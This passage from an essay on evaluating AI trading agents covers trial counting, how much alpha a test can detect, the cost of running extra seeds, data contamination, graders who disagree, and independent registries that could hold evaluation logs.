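For requirements 4 and 5, the tester reruns only the winning configuration. If the company instead reran all 200 configurations on the corrected data and picked a new winner, it would have to log 400 trials, although the two sets would overlap heavily.

The eighth requirement most affects how to interpret the return. The ten runs beat Treasury bills by an average of 18 points, or 17 after costs. The market beat bills by 12 points that year and the agent's beta was 1.25, so market exposure alone should have earned 1.25 × 12 = 15 points. That leaves 2 points of alpha after costs.

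The smallest alpha a test can detect depends on how long the test runs and how volatile the part of the agent's return that the market doesn't explain is. If that volatility is 8% a year, one year of data estimates alpha with a standard error of 8 points. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the true alpha then has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 22 points. An alpha of 10 points a year would be extraordinary and would still take five years to detect, while an alpha of 2 points would take about 125 years.

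So the live period could not have confirmed the agent's skill, because the smallest alpha detectable over six months is about 16 points. But it could reveal failures that the backtest could not, such as sending invalid orders or trading on a broken news feed. At the end, the company can say that it has a working prototype whose return came mainly from holding stocks. The agent may still have skill, since a 95% interval for the first year's alpha runs from about −14 to +18 points.

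### Objections

Point-in-time data are expensive, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that strict requirements could exclude small universities and independent researchers. Of the 50 people who answered every required question in their survey, 28% named access to such data as the biggest obstacle, and half named a lack of tools. Kong and colleagues reply that researchers without the data should make a narrower claim, which seems right. A student with data on ten current companies can still show that an agent follows instructions or trades too much.

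The cost of model calls is a weaker excuse for not running extra seeds. Nguyen and Pham estimate that a system of seven agents costs $0.50 to $2.00 per daily decision, so one simulated year costs $125 to $500 and trying 200 configurations costs $25,000 to $100,000. Running the best configuration with nine more seeds would add about $1,100 to $4,500, which a company could cover by trying nine fewer configurations.

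The objection about delay is harder to answer. A model may be replaced before six months of live trading are over, and for the invented agent, six months produced almost no evidence of skill. Some critics would therefore postpone these requirements until a system is mature. Levels of claim solve part of the problem, because a team can publish a backtest on the first day as long as the team labels it as one. But someone who must choose between two new agents now still has to do so without good evidence of skill. They would do better to look at costs, exposure and risk limits, which can be observed much sooner.

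Strict tests often reject agents with real skill when their edge is modest, as in Zheng's simulations. Testing fewer configurations makes this less common. Evaluators should also call rejected agents "unproven" instead of "failed". An investor risking 1% of a portfolio may reasonably accept weaker evidence than a pension fund would.

Firms also have good reasons to keep their trials secret, since competitors could use a list of failed strategies to avoid repeating them. But calculating the deflated Sharpe ratio doesn't require disclosing the strategies. A firm could publish the number of trials and the spread of their Sharpe ratios, and show the details to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. Publishing a hash of each day's log would make later changes detectable without revealing the contents, though it wouldn't reveal trials the firm never logged.

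The objection I find most serious is that researchers can meet a checklist on paper only.

Cai and colleagues' contamination certificate passed all five models because the models' stated cutoffs came before the test. Claude Opus 4.7's stated cutoff was January 2026, and the test began on 2 March. That margin is thin because, as Kong and colleagues note, models sometimes contain information about events after their stated cutoffs. The software is supposed to report that an agent "beats all benchmarks" only if it beats the equal split, the S&P 500 fund and cash. In the daily results, the researchers gave that verdict for beating only the fund and cash.

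Graders also disagree. Nguyen and Pham credit TradingAgents with controlling contamination, but Xu and colleagues found that its paper disclosed nothing about the model's memory. In their text, Xu and colleagues count four studies that adequately cover different market conditions, but in their table they count six. They warn that an "adequate" grade means only that a study documented something, not that the study did it correctly.

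A reporting requirement is harder to fake when meeting it produces something other people can rerun. For example, a downloadable simulator with a stated number of planted leaks for outsiders to find is much harder to fake than a claim to have checked for look-ahead bias.

### Who could hold the log and the sealed data?

A developer who keeps the only log can leave things out of it. Ren and colleagues rank evidence roughly as an auditor would, with the agent's explanation at the bottom, internal records above it, and confirmation from an exchange or broker at the top. By that ranking, a log in the developer's files is weak evidence even if every entry is true.

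In a bank, the natural choice to keep the log is the team that validates models independently of their developers. It could run the scoring program, so that every result developers get is logged. However, the US model risk guidance that took effect in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI, so banks can't simply rely on it for a standard. The validators also work for the company that wants to sell the agent.

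An outside host could run the simulator and count every submission, much as Everesteer kept its final test periods private. This would work well for trials on the host's own data, but past prices are public. A team could tune its agent at home for months and submit it once, and the host's log would show a single trial. Nobody can really keep the history of the S&P 500 private, because the developers lived through it and the model has probably read about it.

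Future data don't have this weakness. A team could deposit a hash of the frozen agent with a registry, name the start and end dates, and let a broker record the trades and prices, so that the evidence wouldn't depend on the team's own report. The team would have to register every account in advance, because otherwise it could open twenty and publicise only the best. If the registry published abandoned accounts alongside successful ones, it would also help track agents that disappear from the record, which no single team's log can do.
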